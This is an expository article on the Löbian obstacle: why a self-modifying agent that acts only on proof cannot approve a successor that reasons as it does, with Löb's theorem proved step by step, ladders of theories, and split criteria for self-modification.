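# Decision criteria for self-modifying agents and the Löbian obstacle to self-trust

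## What does it mean to act only on proof, and what does Löb's theorem say?

A self-modifying agent is a system that can rewrite its own program or build another system to continue its work. It needs a decision criterion, which is a test that an action or rewrite must pass before the agent carries it out. One very demanding criterion is to act only after proving mathematically that the result will be the one the agent wants. An agent that uses this criterion cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

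Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, released as a draft in June 2013. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of agents much like themselves, which approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. MIRI's announcement of the draft, *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), described the result as partial. The paper shows that technical methods can avoid the obstacle but leaves open what the fundamental criterion should be for a self-modifying agent that works with probabilities.

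Real systems rarely prove anything about their actions, but MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives a reason to study agents that act only on proof: Löb's theorem shows the basic form of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. Logic also lets a researcher state exactly what an agent can and cannot conclude about itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats these agents as the historical starting point of the subject before moving on to agents that maximise expected utility.

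### An agent that waits for a proof

The simplest agent in the 2013 paper lives in a world that it knows completely and that contains no chance. The same action in the same situation always has the same result. The agent has a goal G, which is a statement about how things turn out, and G ends up either true or false, with no credit for coming close. Write b for the statement that the agent performs some particular action. The agent's criterion of action is then that it does b only after proving

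b → G,

that is, "if the agent does b, then the goal comes about". If it finds no such proof for any action, it does nothing, and the world is left with the null outcome ∅, the harmless result of nothing being done.

For example, a toy world might have two registers, memory cells that each hold a number. Both start at 0. The goal is for them to hold two numbers whose sum is 8 and product is 12. Success is worth $20, leaving the registers alone is worth $0, and any other pair of numbers costs $1,000.

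Two numbers with sum 8 and product 12 are the solutions of t² − 8t + 12 = (t − 2)(t − 6) = 0, so the registers must hold 2 and 6. Let b be the action of writing 2 in one register and 6 in the other. To prove b → G, suppose the agent does b. By the description of the world, the registers then hold 2 and 6. Since 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, G holds. With this proof, the agent may do b. It may also write the two numbers the other way round, because the criterion permits any action that provably achieves G.

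Inaction is the default because taking a bad action costs $1,000, while missing a good one costs only $20. A gambler who guessed a pair would need to be more than 98 per cent sure of it before the guess was worth more, on average, than leaving the registers alone (1,000 divided by 1,020 is about 0.98). With stakes like these, demanding proof is a natural way to be careful.

Proof is also more than is needed for two registers, where the agent could try out pairs of numbers in its calculations. Proof becomes useful when an action has too many consequences to list, as building another agent does.

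### Statements about proofs

What the agent can prove depends on its theory T, a fixed set of axioms and inference rules that contains ordinary arithmetic. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. An agent's theory would also describe its world, including the registers and the agent's own program. A proof in T is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by one of the rules. A computer can check such a list line by line without using the meaning of the statements.

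An agent that judges its own reasoning, or a copy's, must be able to prove things about proofs. Arithmetic is about numbers, so T needs a way to represent formulas and proofs as numbers. Kurt Gödel supplied one in 1931. Each symbol of the theory's language gets a number, and a rule combines these into a single number for each formula and each proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* notes that many codings will work, provided that the method is purely mechanical. The number of a statement φ is written ⌜φ⌝ and serves as φ's name inside T.

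Checking a proof is now a calculation. "The number n encodes a proof of the statement with number m" is a claim about two whole numbers, like "n is divisible by m" but more complicated. So T can express the claim that some number encodes a proof of φ. The symbol for this claim is □⌜φ⌝, which reads "φ is provable in T".

The statements φ and □⌜φ⌝ are easy to confuse. The equation 2 + 6 = 8 is about three small numbers, while □⌜2 + 6 = 8⌝ is about the existence of an enormous number that encodes a proof of the equation in T. Both are true here, but in general a true statement may not be provable in T, and T can prove false statements if one of its axioms is false.

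Two properties of a theory matter for everything that follows. T is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. T can express its own consistency as ¬□⌜0 = 1⌝, "there is no proof in T that 0 = 1". T is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because a theory may avoid contradicting itself and still prove something false. T cannot express its own soundness in one sentence, since arithmetic has no predicate for the truth of all its own statements. What T can express is the soundness schema, an endless family of sentences, one for each statement φ:

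□⌜φ⌝ → φ.

"If φ is provable in T, then φ."

An agent that reasons in T already accepts the conclusion of every proof it has in front of it. When it proves that 2 and 6 satisfy the goal, it acts on the result without a separate step of trusting the proof. Accepting the soundness schema is a larger commitment. The agent must accept that any proof of φ that might exist would have a true conclusion, before it has seen such a proof and perhaps while it has no idea whether φ is true. For a theory like T, this larger commitment does not follow from the smaller one, although to most people it seems that an agent that endorses every step of its reasoning can endorse the whole.

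### What Gödel and Löb proved

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that if T is consistent and a mechanical procedure can list its axioms, then T does not prove ¬□⌜0 = 1⌝, the sentence that expresses T's own consistency.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the theorem concerns only what a given system can derive, and people can establish the consistency of many theories by other conclusive arguments. Mathematicians prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic in set theory, for instance. That is little help to an agent that acts only on proofs in T, because an argument from outside T is not such a proof.

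Löb's theorem came out of a puzzle about self-reference. Gödel had built a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable". In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that amounts to "this sentence is provable". Is H provable, or can the theory not settle it? Neither answer is obviously wrong, since H would be true if it had a proof and false if it had none. Löb, in *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin*, answered that H is provable, and the general result behind his answer is this:

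If T proves □⌜φ⌝ → φ, then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem applies directly to Henkin's sentence H. T proves that H and □⌜H⌝ are equivalent, so it proves □⌜H⌝ → H and, by the theorem, H.

If T proves φ, then it trivially proves □⌜φ⌝ → φ, because "if anything at all, then φ" follows from φ. Löb's theorem says that T can prove □⌜φ⌝ → φ only in these trivial cases, so a consistent T cannot prove every instance of the soundness schema. For example, suppose T could prove "if T proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", which sounds like the least that a mathematician would grant about their own methods. Then T would prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody expects to settle the conjecture by declaring confidence in their own proofs, so a trustworthy T must not prove that sentence unless it also has a real proof of the conjecture.

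### The proof

The Open Logic Project, a free textbook on logic, introduces Löb's theorem with a trick argument that contains the main idea. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose that X is true. Then, as X states, if X is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we supposed that X is true, Santa Claus exists. We have therefore shown that if X is true, then Santa Claus exists. But this is exactly what X states, so X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

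The trick fails in arithmetic because T has no predicate meaning "true" to build X from. T does have a predicate meaning "provable in T". If we use "provable" instead of "true", the argument works except for the step from a statement being provable to the statement itself, which the hypothesis of Löb's theorem supplies.

The proof needs three facts about □, the provability conditions. For all statements φ and χ:

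- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □⌜φ⌝. Given an actual proof, T can check it, since checking is a finite calculation.
- Distribution: T proves □⌜φ → χ⌝ → (□⌜φ⌝ → □⌜χ⌝). Given a proof of "if φ then χ" and a proof of φ, one gets a proof of χ by putting them end to end and adding a line.
- Internal necessitation: T proves □⌜φ⌝ → □⌜□⌜φ⌝⌝. T can itself establish that whatever has a proof has a proof of its provability.

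*Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016) recounts that Gödel only sketched the proof of his second theorem and never published the full details he had promised. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays later supplied them, isolating conditions on proofs to keep the long argument in order. Löb then restated these conditions in terms of provability alone, giving them their present form. Internal necessitation takes the most work to prove. Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) prove it by formalizing inside T the argument that establishes necessitation from outside T.

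The last ingredient is a self-referential sentence. A result of Gödel's, the diagonal lemma, says that for any property of numbers that T can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own number has that property. Applied here, it gives a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□⌜L⌝ → φ).

L, the arithmetical counterpart of X, means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". If T proves □⌜φ⌝ → φ, then T also proves each of the following lines.

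1. L → (□⌜L⌝ → φ). This is one half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □⌜L → (□⌜L⌝ → φ)⌝. Line 1 has a proof, so by necessitation T proves that it has one.
3. □⌜L⌝ → □⌜□⌜L⌝ → φ⌝. By distribution: if L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then φ".
4. □⌜L⌝ → (□⌜□⌜L⌝⌝ → □⌜φ⌝). By distribution again: if L is provable, and its provability is provable too, then φ is provable.
5. □⌜L⌝ → □⌜□⌜L⌝⌝. Internal necessitation supplies the extra premise that line 4 asked for.
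6. □⌜L⌝ → □⌜φ⌝. Lines 4 and 5 together: if L is provable, φ is provable.
7. □⌜L⌝ → φ. The assumption enters here, and only here. It turns "φ is provable" into φ.
8. L. Line 7 is exactly what L amounts to, so the other half of the equivalence gives L.
9. □⌜L⌝. T has just proved L, so by necessitation it proves that L is provable.
10. φ. From lines 7 and 9.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ, even a false one. The problem starts at line 7, where a seemingly harmless sentence of self-trust allows T to go from the provability of φ to φ itself. The definition of L then turns that conclusion into a proof of its own premise.

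Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be 0 = 1. Because T refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □⌜0 = 1⌝ → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□⌜0 = 1⌝, which states that T is consistent. If T proved its own consistency, it would by Löb's theorem prove 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that a course can therefore prove Löb's theorem first and get Gödel's as a corollary. The result also shows that a theory can be consistent without being sound. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent produces no contradiction, even though the resulting theory proves a falsehood.

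Very little in the derivation depends on □ meaning provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) observes that standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same three conditions: the agent knows what its logic proves, knows what follows from what it knows, and knows that it knows it. Several of these logics also have the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. If the agent can form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that a logic with this axiom proves every statement. Replacing proof with knowledge therefore does not by itself avoid the Löbian obstacle.

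Limiting computing time does not remove the paradox either. A real agent can only search proofs up to some length, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length, which holds once the bound is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies this version to a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The program cooperates if it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays against a copy of itself, the statement "the other will cooperate" is true if the search finds a proof of it. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so the proof is self-fulfilling in a desirable way: with a long enough search, both copies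 find it and cooperate.

### An agent that proves what it will not do

The criterion b → G has a weakness even when no copies or successors are involved. Its arrow is the material conditional, which is true whenever the part before the arrow is false. So if the agent does not do b, "If the agent does b, then G" is true for any G.

In the register world, let b now be the action of writing 5 in both registers, which would make the sum 10 and the product 25 and would cost $1,000. If the agent could prove that it will not take this action, it could prove b → G in one more line. The criterion would then permit b, even though the agent could equally prove that writing two fives would *not* achieve the goal, because the criterion requires only a proof of b → G.

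For the simplest agent, the limits on self-knowledge prevent this. Suppose the agent does b whenever its search finds a proof of b → G, and T correctly describes the agent's program. If T proved that the agent will not do b, it would also prove b → G, so the search would find that proof and the agent would do b. T can prove the result of this computation, so it would also prove that the agent does b, contradicting itself. A consistent T therefore never proves that such an agent will not do b. Gödel's theorem leads to the same conclusion. To prove that it will not do b, the agent would have to prove that b → G has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so this would also prove that T is consistent, which a consistent T cannot do.

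Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard the conditional as a risk in systems built to get around Löb's theorem. The risk is worth taking seriously because these systems may lose this protection. The simple agent is safe because it can't prove enough about its own reasoning to predict that it will not take an action. A system that gets around Löb's theorem is meant to prove more about its own reasoning, so it may be able to prove that it will not take some action. The criterion would then permit that action.

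*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) examines what an agent should do when someone shows it a proof, in its own theory, that it will take a certain action. It describes a pitfall in complying and another in being willing to defy the proof. The pitfall of complying follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose the agent's program makes it write two fives whenever it finds a proof that it will do so. T describes the program, so T proves "if it is provable that the agent writes two fives, then the agent writes two fives". By Löb's theorem, T proves that the agent writes two fives. The agent finds the proof and loses $1,000, even though the proof doesn't depend on whether the action is good.

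The agent needs to know what would happen if it did b, whether or not it will. The ordinary logic of T has no connective for this kind of counterfactual, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff keep the material conditional in their criterion.

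## Why can an agent not prove that a copy of itself will act well?

Suppose the agent in the register world, the parent, can build a second agent, the successor, to write the numbers in its place. Like the parent, the successor has goal G, reasons in theory T and acts only on proof. Building the successor is also an action, so the parent must first prove something about that action.

A parent agent should find it easy to approve a copy of itself as its successor, since it can read every line of the copy's program and confirm that the two reason in exactly the same way. If the parent is willing to act on its own proofs, it seems it should be willing to let the copy act on proofs of the same kind.

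### Allowing for a successor that does nothing

The criterion b → G is too strict here even apart from Löb's theorem. The successor might search for a proof and find none, in which case it would do nothing and the registers would stay at 0. The parent cannot rule this out unless it works out in advance how the search will go. So even a parent that fully trusted the successor's reasoning could not prove that building the successor brings about G.

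The parent can still hope to prove that the result will be either the goal or the harmless null outcome ∅. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore weaken the criterion to

b → (∅ ∨ G),

The weaker criterion, which parent and successor both use, is that if the agent does b, then either nothing comes of it or the goal comes about. In the register world, it permits results worth $20 or $0 and excludes those that cost $1,000. Leaving both registers untouched counts as ∅, so a successor that never does anything passes the test. The criterion keeps the agent from doing harm, but its designers must find another way to make it useful.

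### The parent's argument

Let s be the action of building the successor. The parent tries to prove s → (∅ ∨ G). The natural argument has five lines, each of which assumes that the parent has taken action s.

1. Whenever the successor takes an action b, T proves b → (∅ ∨ G). The parent learns this by reading the successor's program, which touches the registers only after it has found such a proof. In symbols, b → □⌜b → (∅ ∨ G)⌝.
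2. If T proves b → (∅ ∨ G), then b → (∅ ∨ G) is true. In symbols, □⌜b → (∅ ∨ G)⌝ → (b → (∅ ∨ G)).
3. So every action that the successor takes leads to ∅ or G.
4. If the successor takes no action, the result is ∅.
5. Either way, the result is ∅ or G.

T can prove lines 1 and 4, which are facts about a program and two registers. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. But line 2 is an instance of the soundness schema for T, and the parent needs it for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 for a particular b only if T already proves b → (∅ ∨ G).

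This is not a problem for writing 2 and 6, because T proves that the action achieves the goal. The argument fails for bad actions, such as writing 5 in both registers. If the parent could prove line 2 for that action, T would also prove, by Löb's theorem, that writing two fives is acceptable. The successor could find the same proof, and its criterion would then permit the action, which costs $1,000.

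The parent cannot rule out the two fives without running the successor's search, even though it can prove that they have the wrong sum. It would have to prove that the search will never find a faulty proof in their favour, which means proving that a certain statement has no proof in T. A consistent T cannot prove this, for the same reason that the simple agent could not prove that it will not take an action.

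*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states that a proof system can trust itself only about statements it can already prove. Such trust doesn't help a parent agent, which builds a successor to settle questions that the parent has not settled.

It also does little to help if the parent tries to show only that the successor's conclusions never contradict each other, rather than that they are true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* examines KD45, the usual logic of belief, which replaces the axiom that beliefs are true with the weaker axiom that an agent never believes both a statement and its negation. Self-reference still leads such an agent to believe a contradiction.

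### The same gap in an agent that compares actions

The difficulty also appears in agents whose goals can be met to different degrees. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares study an agent made up of a suggester and a verifier. The agent also has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each thing it might observe and can be as simple as "do nothing". The suggester, which nobody has to trust, proposes an action along with a proof in T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. Expected utility is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If the verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default.

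The agent's designers can easily convince themselves that this is safe. The agent either follows its default policy or does something that T proves to be at least as good. The designers believe what T proves, so they conclude that the agent does at least as well as the default.

Suppose the suggester proposes rewriting the whole agent into a new one of the same design, with a new suggester and a new fallback policy. To justify the rewrite, the agent has to prove two things in T. The first is that following the new fallback policy after the rewrite would do at least as well as the old default. This is a claim about the world, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove it. The second is that the new agent will do at least as well as its own fallback policy. The designers had an argument for this, but it relied on their belief that T is sound. T does not include that assumption, so the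 agent cannot repeat the reasoning that led to its own construction.

Again by Löb's theorem, if T did contain the belief, it would prove that every possible action, after every possible observation, is at least as good as the new default policy. That default would provably be the worst policy, so the verifier would accept any replacement.

In this framework, the agent treats its future self as an ordinary part of its surroundings, so it must justify even the choice to leave its program unchanged. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot use the argument above to justify waiting one step without changing its program.

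### A ladder of theories

Giving the parent the missing sentences as extra axioms fails if they concern the parent's own theory. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the diagonal lemma allows a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema, but such a theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

A theory can, however, safely assert the soundness of a weaker one. Let T+1 be the theory T with the soundness schema for T added as new axioms:

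□_T⌜φ⌝ → φ, for every statement φ.

T+2 adds the soundness schema for T+1 in the same way, and so on. Suppose the parent reasons in T+1 and the successor in T. The successor's actions then come with proofs in T, so line 2 of the parent's argument is one of the parent's axioms. The parent can therefore complete the argument and may build the successor. Löb's theorem does not block this, because it applies only when the claim is about proofs in the same theory in which it is proved.

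Fallenstein and Soares take ZFC as their bottom theory T0, and each T(n+1) adds the soundness schema for Tn. Their version of the schema allows a number variable: for every number k, if Tn proves φ(k), then φ(k). All of these theories are consistent if ZFC remains consistent after adding the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is a very large infinite set that ZFC alone cannot prove to exist.

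An agent that starts at T7 can justify rewriting itself into an agent that reasons in T6. It does not have to examine the T6 agent's successors one by one, because it already accepts that theorems of T6 are true, including any theorem that building a T5 agent is safe. The T6 agent can then move to T5, the T5 agent to T4, and so on, until the seventh rewrite produces an agent at T0. This agent has no axioms about the soundness of any theory in the ladder, so it cannot justify an eighth rewrite in the same way.

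An agent that starts at T+1000 can approve only a limited number of successive rewrites, and starting at an infinite level does not remove the limit. The ordinals extend the counting numbers with a number ω that comes after all the finite ones, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The theory T+ω has all the axioms of T+1, T+2 and every other finite level, so a parent that reasons in T+ω can approve a successor at any finite level. It cannot approve a successor that also reasons in T+ω, because that would mean trusting its own theory. It therefore has to choose a finite level, and if it chooses T+1,000,000, the successor has a million rewrites left.

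Starting at a higher level does not change this. An agent at ω+5 can take five steps down to ω, but the next step must be to a finite level. Every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, however large its first term. Starting at an infinite level therefore removes any limit fixed in advance on the number of rewrites, but each chain of agents is still finite.

With each step down, the agent also loses some of its mathematics. T+1 proves that T is consistent, and T does not. The lost theorems include some that are not about proofs, as a game with a hydra shows. The hydra is a branching tree whose tips are its heads. When the player cuts off a head, the hydra may grow many copies of a nearby part of itself, with more copies as the game goes on. The player always wins eventually, whatever order they cut the heads in. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height,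 such as 3 or 50, but not for all hydras at once.

Peano arithmetic can, however, prove that it has a proof for every height. If we add the soundness schema with a number variable, those proofs must be correct, and the general statement follows. Suppose an agent's job is to start a hydra-playing program only if the program is sure to finish against every hydra. A parent one level above Peano arithmetic could prove this and start the program. The successor it can approve reasons in Peano arithmetic, so it would find no proof and do nothing. Rewriting itself would therefore make the agent worse at this task, even if it did so to improve.

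### Three principles that conflict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claim that the obstacle arises only when a designer demands three desirable properties of a self-modifying agent at once.

The Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that a parent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and do so effectively. If they could have predicted every move, they could have played as well as the machine. According to Arbital, the principle becomes a rule in the formal work that the parent may refer to the successor's actions only in general terms, as in "for every action b that the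 successor takes". Line 1 of the parent's argument has this form. The principle matters most when a successor is much more intelligent than its parent, which is the case MIRI had in mind in its 2015 report.

Under the tiling principle, an agent should be able to approve successors that are built and justified in the same way it is. A T7 agent that can approve only a T6 agent does not satisfy this principle.

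Under the naturalistic principle, an agent should treat its own hardware and code like any other part of the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent with the traditional model, in which the agent acts on its environment from outside and never has to reason about its own parts. The parent must therefore apply the same test to building a successor as it does to writing numbers in a register.

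The argument for the claim is that a designer can avoid the obstacle by giving up any one of the principles. Using the ladder of theories means giving up tiling. A designer who gives up naturalism can use a separate rule for self-modification, under which the parent no longer has to show that the successor's conclusions are true.

The most direct way to avoid the Löbian obstacle is to give up the Vingean principle. Suppose the successor must send the parent each action it wants to take, along with the proof. If the parent checks the proof and finds it valid, it has itself proved b → (∅ ∨ G) in T. It then doesn't need line 2, because it already accepts conclusions whose proofs it has seen.

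*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes a similar discipline for software that can change itself. A person, a search program or a language model may propose a change, but must supply a proof with it, which a small trusted checker verifies before the change is made. In the paper's demonstration, a program alters the interpreter that runs it so that a number in the function position is multiplied by the numbers after it. The expression (2 3 4) then gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker accepts this change because a proof shows that it only extends the interpreter's existing behavior. It rejects another change, which would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The program can also change the rule for accepting changes, but only by satisfying another checker one level up.

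This works well when a parent is there to do the checking, but the parent has to keep running, and the successor can act no faster than the parent can read. The arrangement may still be worthwhile, because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. But an agent that rewrites its own program leaves no parent behind. It would have to do all the checking before the rewrite, which means working out what its successor will do in every situation and why. An agent that can do that has little to gain from the rewrite, except perhaps a faster way of carrying out decisions it has already made.

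These escapes support the claim for agents that act only on proof, but the claim does not extend to every agent. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although Armstrong did not show that such agents approve their successors.

### What a solution has to provide

A designer who wants to keep all three principles needs a way to judge proposed solutions, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set four requirements for them. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) restates several of these requirements as puzzles about a machine that is allowed to act once it has proved a certain statement.

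Indefinitely tiling trust means that agents can keep approving successors through any number of generations without a steady loss of trust or mathematical strength. For example, an agent might look after a dam for centuries, moving to a new computer and rewriting itself every ten years. If it starts at T7, it can justify the moves in years 10 to 70, but not the one in year 80. A solution would let the agent justify that move, and every later one, on the same grounds as the first.

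Under reflectively coherent quantified belief, an agent that proves it can prove φ(n) for every number n should also be able to conclude that φ(n) holds for every n. An agent isn't flawed just because it can prove each case but not the general statement. In Weaver's example, a calculation might show, for each n, that the first n digits of π contain no run of 100 nines, without there being any single reason why no such run ever occurs. The problem arises when the agent has also proved that all the individual proofs exist, and still can't prove the general statement. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic has this problem with the hydras.

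Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet. Weaver shows this with the statement "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that it proves this statement for every number g, by considering two cases. If g does not encode such a proof, T can confirm this by a finite calculation. If g does encode such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including the statement about g. If T could then conclude that no g encodes a proof of 0 = 1, it would have proved its own consistency, which no consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and has a mechanical list of axioms can do. No such theory can therefore satisfy the requirement for every φ. Weaver still thinks it reasonable for the machine to act in such a case as if it had proved the general statement, so the requirement now concerns only what the agent may do.

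Reflective trust is an agent's trust in its own future conclusions. An agent can lack this trust even when no successor is involved. Suppose it has a short proof that a proof of the licensing statement exists, and a procedure that is certain to produce that proof, but the proof is too long for any computer to write down. The agent knows how the calculation would end, but without the soundness schema it cannot act until the calculation is finished, so it never acts.

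Naturalistic trust extends the same confidence to reasoning that happens elsewhere in the world. In Weaver's example, the machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, using the machine's own theory, and to report when it has proved the licensing statement. From the report, the machine can conclude that the statement is provable, but not that it is true. It therefore has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that every line will be correct.

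A method that lets an agent approve successors that act may not make the reports of an assistant that only calculates any more useful to it. *Vingean Reflection*, a discussion of open problems in this area, lists naturalistic self-trust among the concerns that remain even after technical solutions to the Löbian obstacle, because an agent still cannot rely on a calculation by any system that it knows shares its axioms and rules of inference.

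## How does a separate rule for self-modification avoid Löb's theorem?

A parent runs into Löb's theorem when it reasons that a statement is true because its successor has proved it. It needs this reasoning only because it has to show that building the successor leads to the goal or to nothing. A designer could instead require the parent to show only that the successor will follow the same criterion as the parent, while still requiring a proof that actions on the outside world achieve the goal.

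Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give a criterion of this kind in their discussion of the naturalistic principle, which it violates. Under this split criterion, the agent may take an action a only after proving ψ(a), where

ψ(a) = [externalOK(a) → (a → G)] ∧ [internalOK(a) → (a → for every action b, b → □⌜ψ(b)⌝)].

The letter a names an action in ψ(a), but when it appears on its own it stands for the statement that the agent takes that action.

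The 2013 paper contains almost no comment on this formula and does not define externalOK or internalOK. It was also an early, unreviewed draft, and Yudkowsky (2013), announcing it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, warned that it might contain mathematical errors. The natural reading is that externalOK(a) holds if a is an action on the outside world, and internalOK(a) holds if a is a self-modification. On this reading, b ranges over the actions that the agent might take after the self-modification.

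The formula ψ makes better sense if its predicates sort actions than if they test whether an action is permissible, even though the "OK" in their names suggests a test. If they were tests, an action that failed both would make both conditionals in ψ true, since a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. The criterion would then permit the action because it had failed.

On that reading, ψ becomes simpler once the agent knows what kind of action it is considering. For an outside action e, internalOK(e) is false, so the half of ψ about self-modification is automatically true. What remains is the outside condition:

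e → G.

For a rewrite r of the agent's own program, the half about outside actions is automatically true. What remains is the rewrite condition:

r → for every later action b, b → □⌜ψ(b)⌝.

In words, if the agent rewrites itself in this way, then it will afterwards take only actions for which T proves ψ.

Neither condition contains the null outcome ∅, which the earlier criterion needed to allow for a successor that does nothing. The rewrite condition doesn't contain G, and an agent that does nothing after a rewrite satisfies it because there is no later action b to check.

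### A definition that contains itself

The symbol ψ appears on both sides of its own definition. Such a definition can be circular, like "a number is special if it is not special," but it can also make sense, like the lease clause "The tenant may sublet only under a lease that contains this clause." That clause refers to its own wording, and a landlord can check whether a new lease contains those words without first deciding what they permit.

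Arithmetic can do the same thing with the diagonal lemma, which supplied the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem. Here the lemma has to produce a formula with a variable, since ψ must apply to many actions. Give each action a number, so that T can refer to it. Then write a template F(a, n) that is the same as the definition of ψ except at the end, where □⌜ψ(b)⌝ becomes

"T proves the sentence that results from putting the number of b into the formula with number n".

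Putting a number into a formula is a mechanical operation on symbols, so T can describe it as a calculation on the symbols' code numbers. The template F(a, n) does not mention ψ, so it is not circular. For most values of n the condition is useless, since n might encode, for example, a formula about prime numbers. But the diagonal lemma guarantees that there is a formula ψ for which T proves, for every action a, that ψ(a) is equivalent to F(a, ⌜ψ⌝).

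ψ occurs on the right only in quotation, inside □⌜ ⌝. Whether T proves ψ(b) depends on which lists of formulas count as proofs, and the agent can check a list without knowing beforehand whether ψ(b) is true.

It helps to write the formula out for short histories. If the agent rewrites itself once and then takes the outside action e, the rewrite condition requires

r → (e → □⌜e → G⌝).

If it makes two rewrites, r₁ and r₂, before taking e, the condition for r₁ requires

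r₁ → (r₂ → □⌜r₂ → (e → □⌜e → G⌝)⌝).

Each further rewrite puts another □ around the statement about the goal. Because ψ refers to itself, one formula of fixed length covers histories of every length.

### Approving a rewrite without the soundness schema

Suppose r installs a new program with a search for actions and a verifier that checks proofs. To approve r, the agent assumes that it has carried out r and argues as follows.

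1. The program now in memory is the one that r wrote there.
2. This program takes an action b only after its verifier has accepted a proof of ψ(b).
3. The verifier accepts only valid proofs in T.
4. So for every action b that the program takes, T proves ψ(b).

The argument can stop here because line 4 is the statement the rewrite condition requires. The parent in the last section needed one more step, which relied on the soundness schema. The agent here never takes the corresponding step from □⌜ψ(b)⌝ to ψ(b).

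Line 3 concerns only whether the verifier recognises lists of formulas that follow the rules of T. It is not a statement of self-trust, because a verifier can recognise these lists perfectly even if one of T's axioms is false. T can therefore prove line 3 from the verifier's code, just as it can prove that a sorting program sorts.

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, sets out the requirements on an ordinary parent in a way that shows which ones the split criterion drops. His agent is of the suggester-verifier kind and lives in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. To approve a successor, it must prove four things in its theory T:

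- The proposed action really does install the successor's program.
- The program takes either its default action or one that a theory T′ proves to be better.
- The successor's default policy is at least as good as the parent's.
- T′ satisfies the soundness schema: whatever T′ proves is true.

Soares notes that the claim about the program follows from inspecting its code, and that the successor can have a different internal design from the parent as long as the claim holds. The Löbian obstacle comes entirely from the last requirement, the schema, which the split criterion does not include. The split criterion keeps requirements similar to those about installation and code, but it does not need the comparison of default policies because the default is to do nothing.

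It is stricter about installation, though. Soares also considers a parent whose attempt to write the new program might fail because of a cosmic ray, a fault or interference by another agent. That parent can include the chance of failure in the rewrite's expected utility and still approve it if the total is high enough. The rewrite condition must hold for every later action, so the agent cannot average over failures in this way. If T does not rule out a cosmic ray turning the new program into one that writes at random, the agent cannot prove line 1 and has to leave its program unchanged.

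An agent that uses the split criterion therefore needs a deterministic description of its own hardware. Yudkowsky defends something close to this assumption in his announcement. Formal logic describes most of the world badly, but a computer chip is an exception because engineers spend energy to keep its memory cells in definite states. Early self-modification would take place inside such a chip.

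The announcement also explains why an agent should want proofs about its rewrites rather than test results. Suppose each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the agent's goals, a risk that may well remain after a program passes a set of tests. Over a thousand rewrites, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the axioms are true, proofs do not add a new risk with each rewrite, so the risk lies mostly in the choice of axioms, which the designers make once. This argument does not settle what the agent should have to prove.

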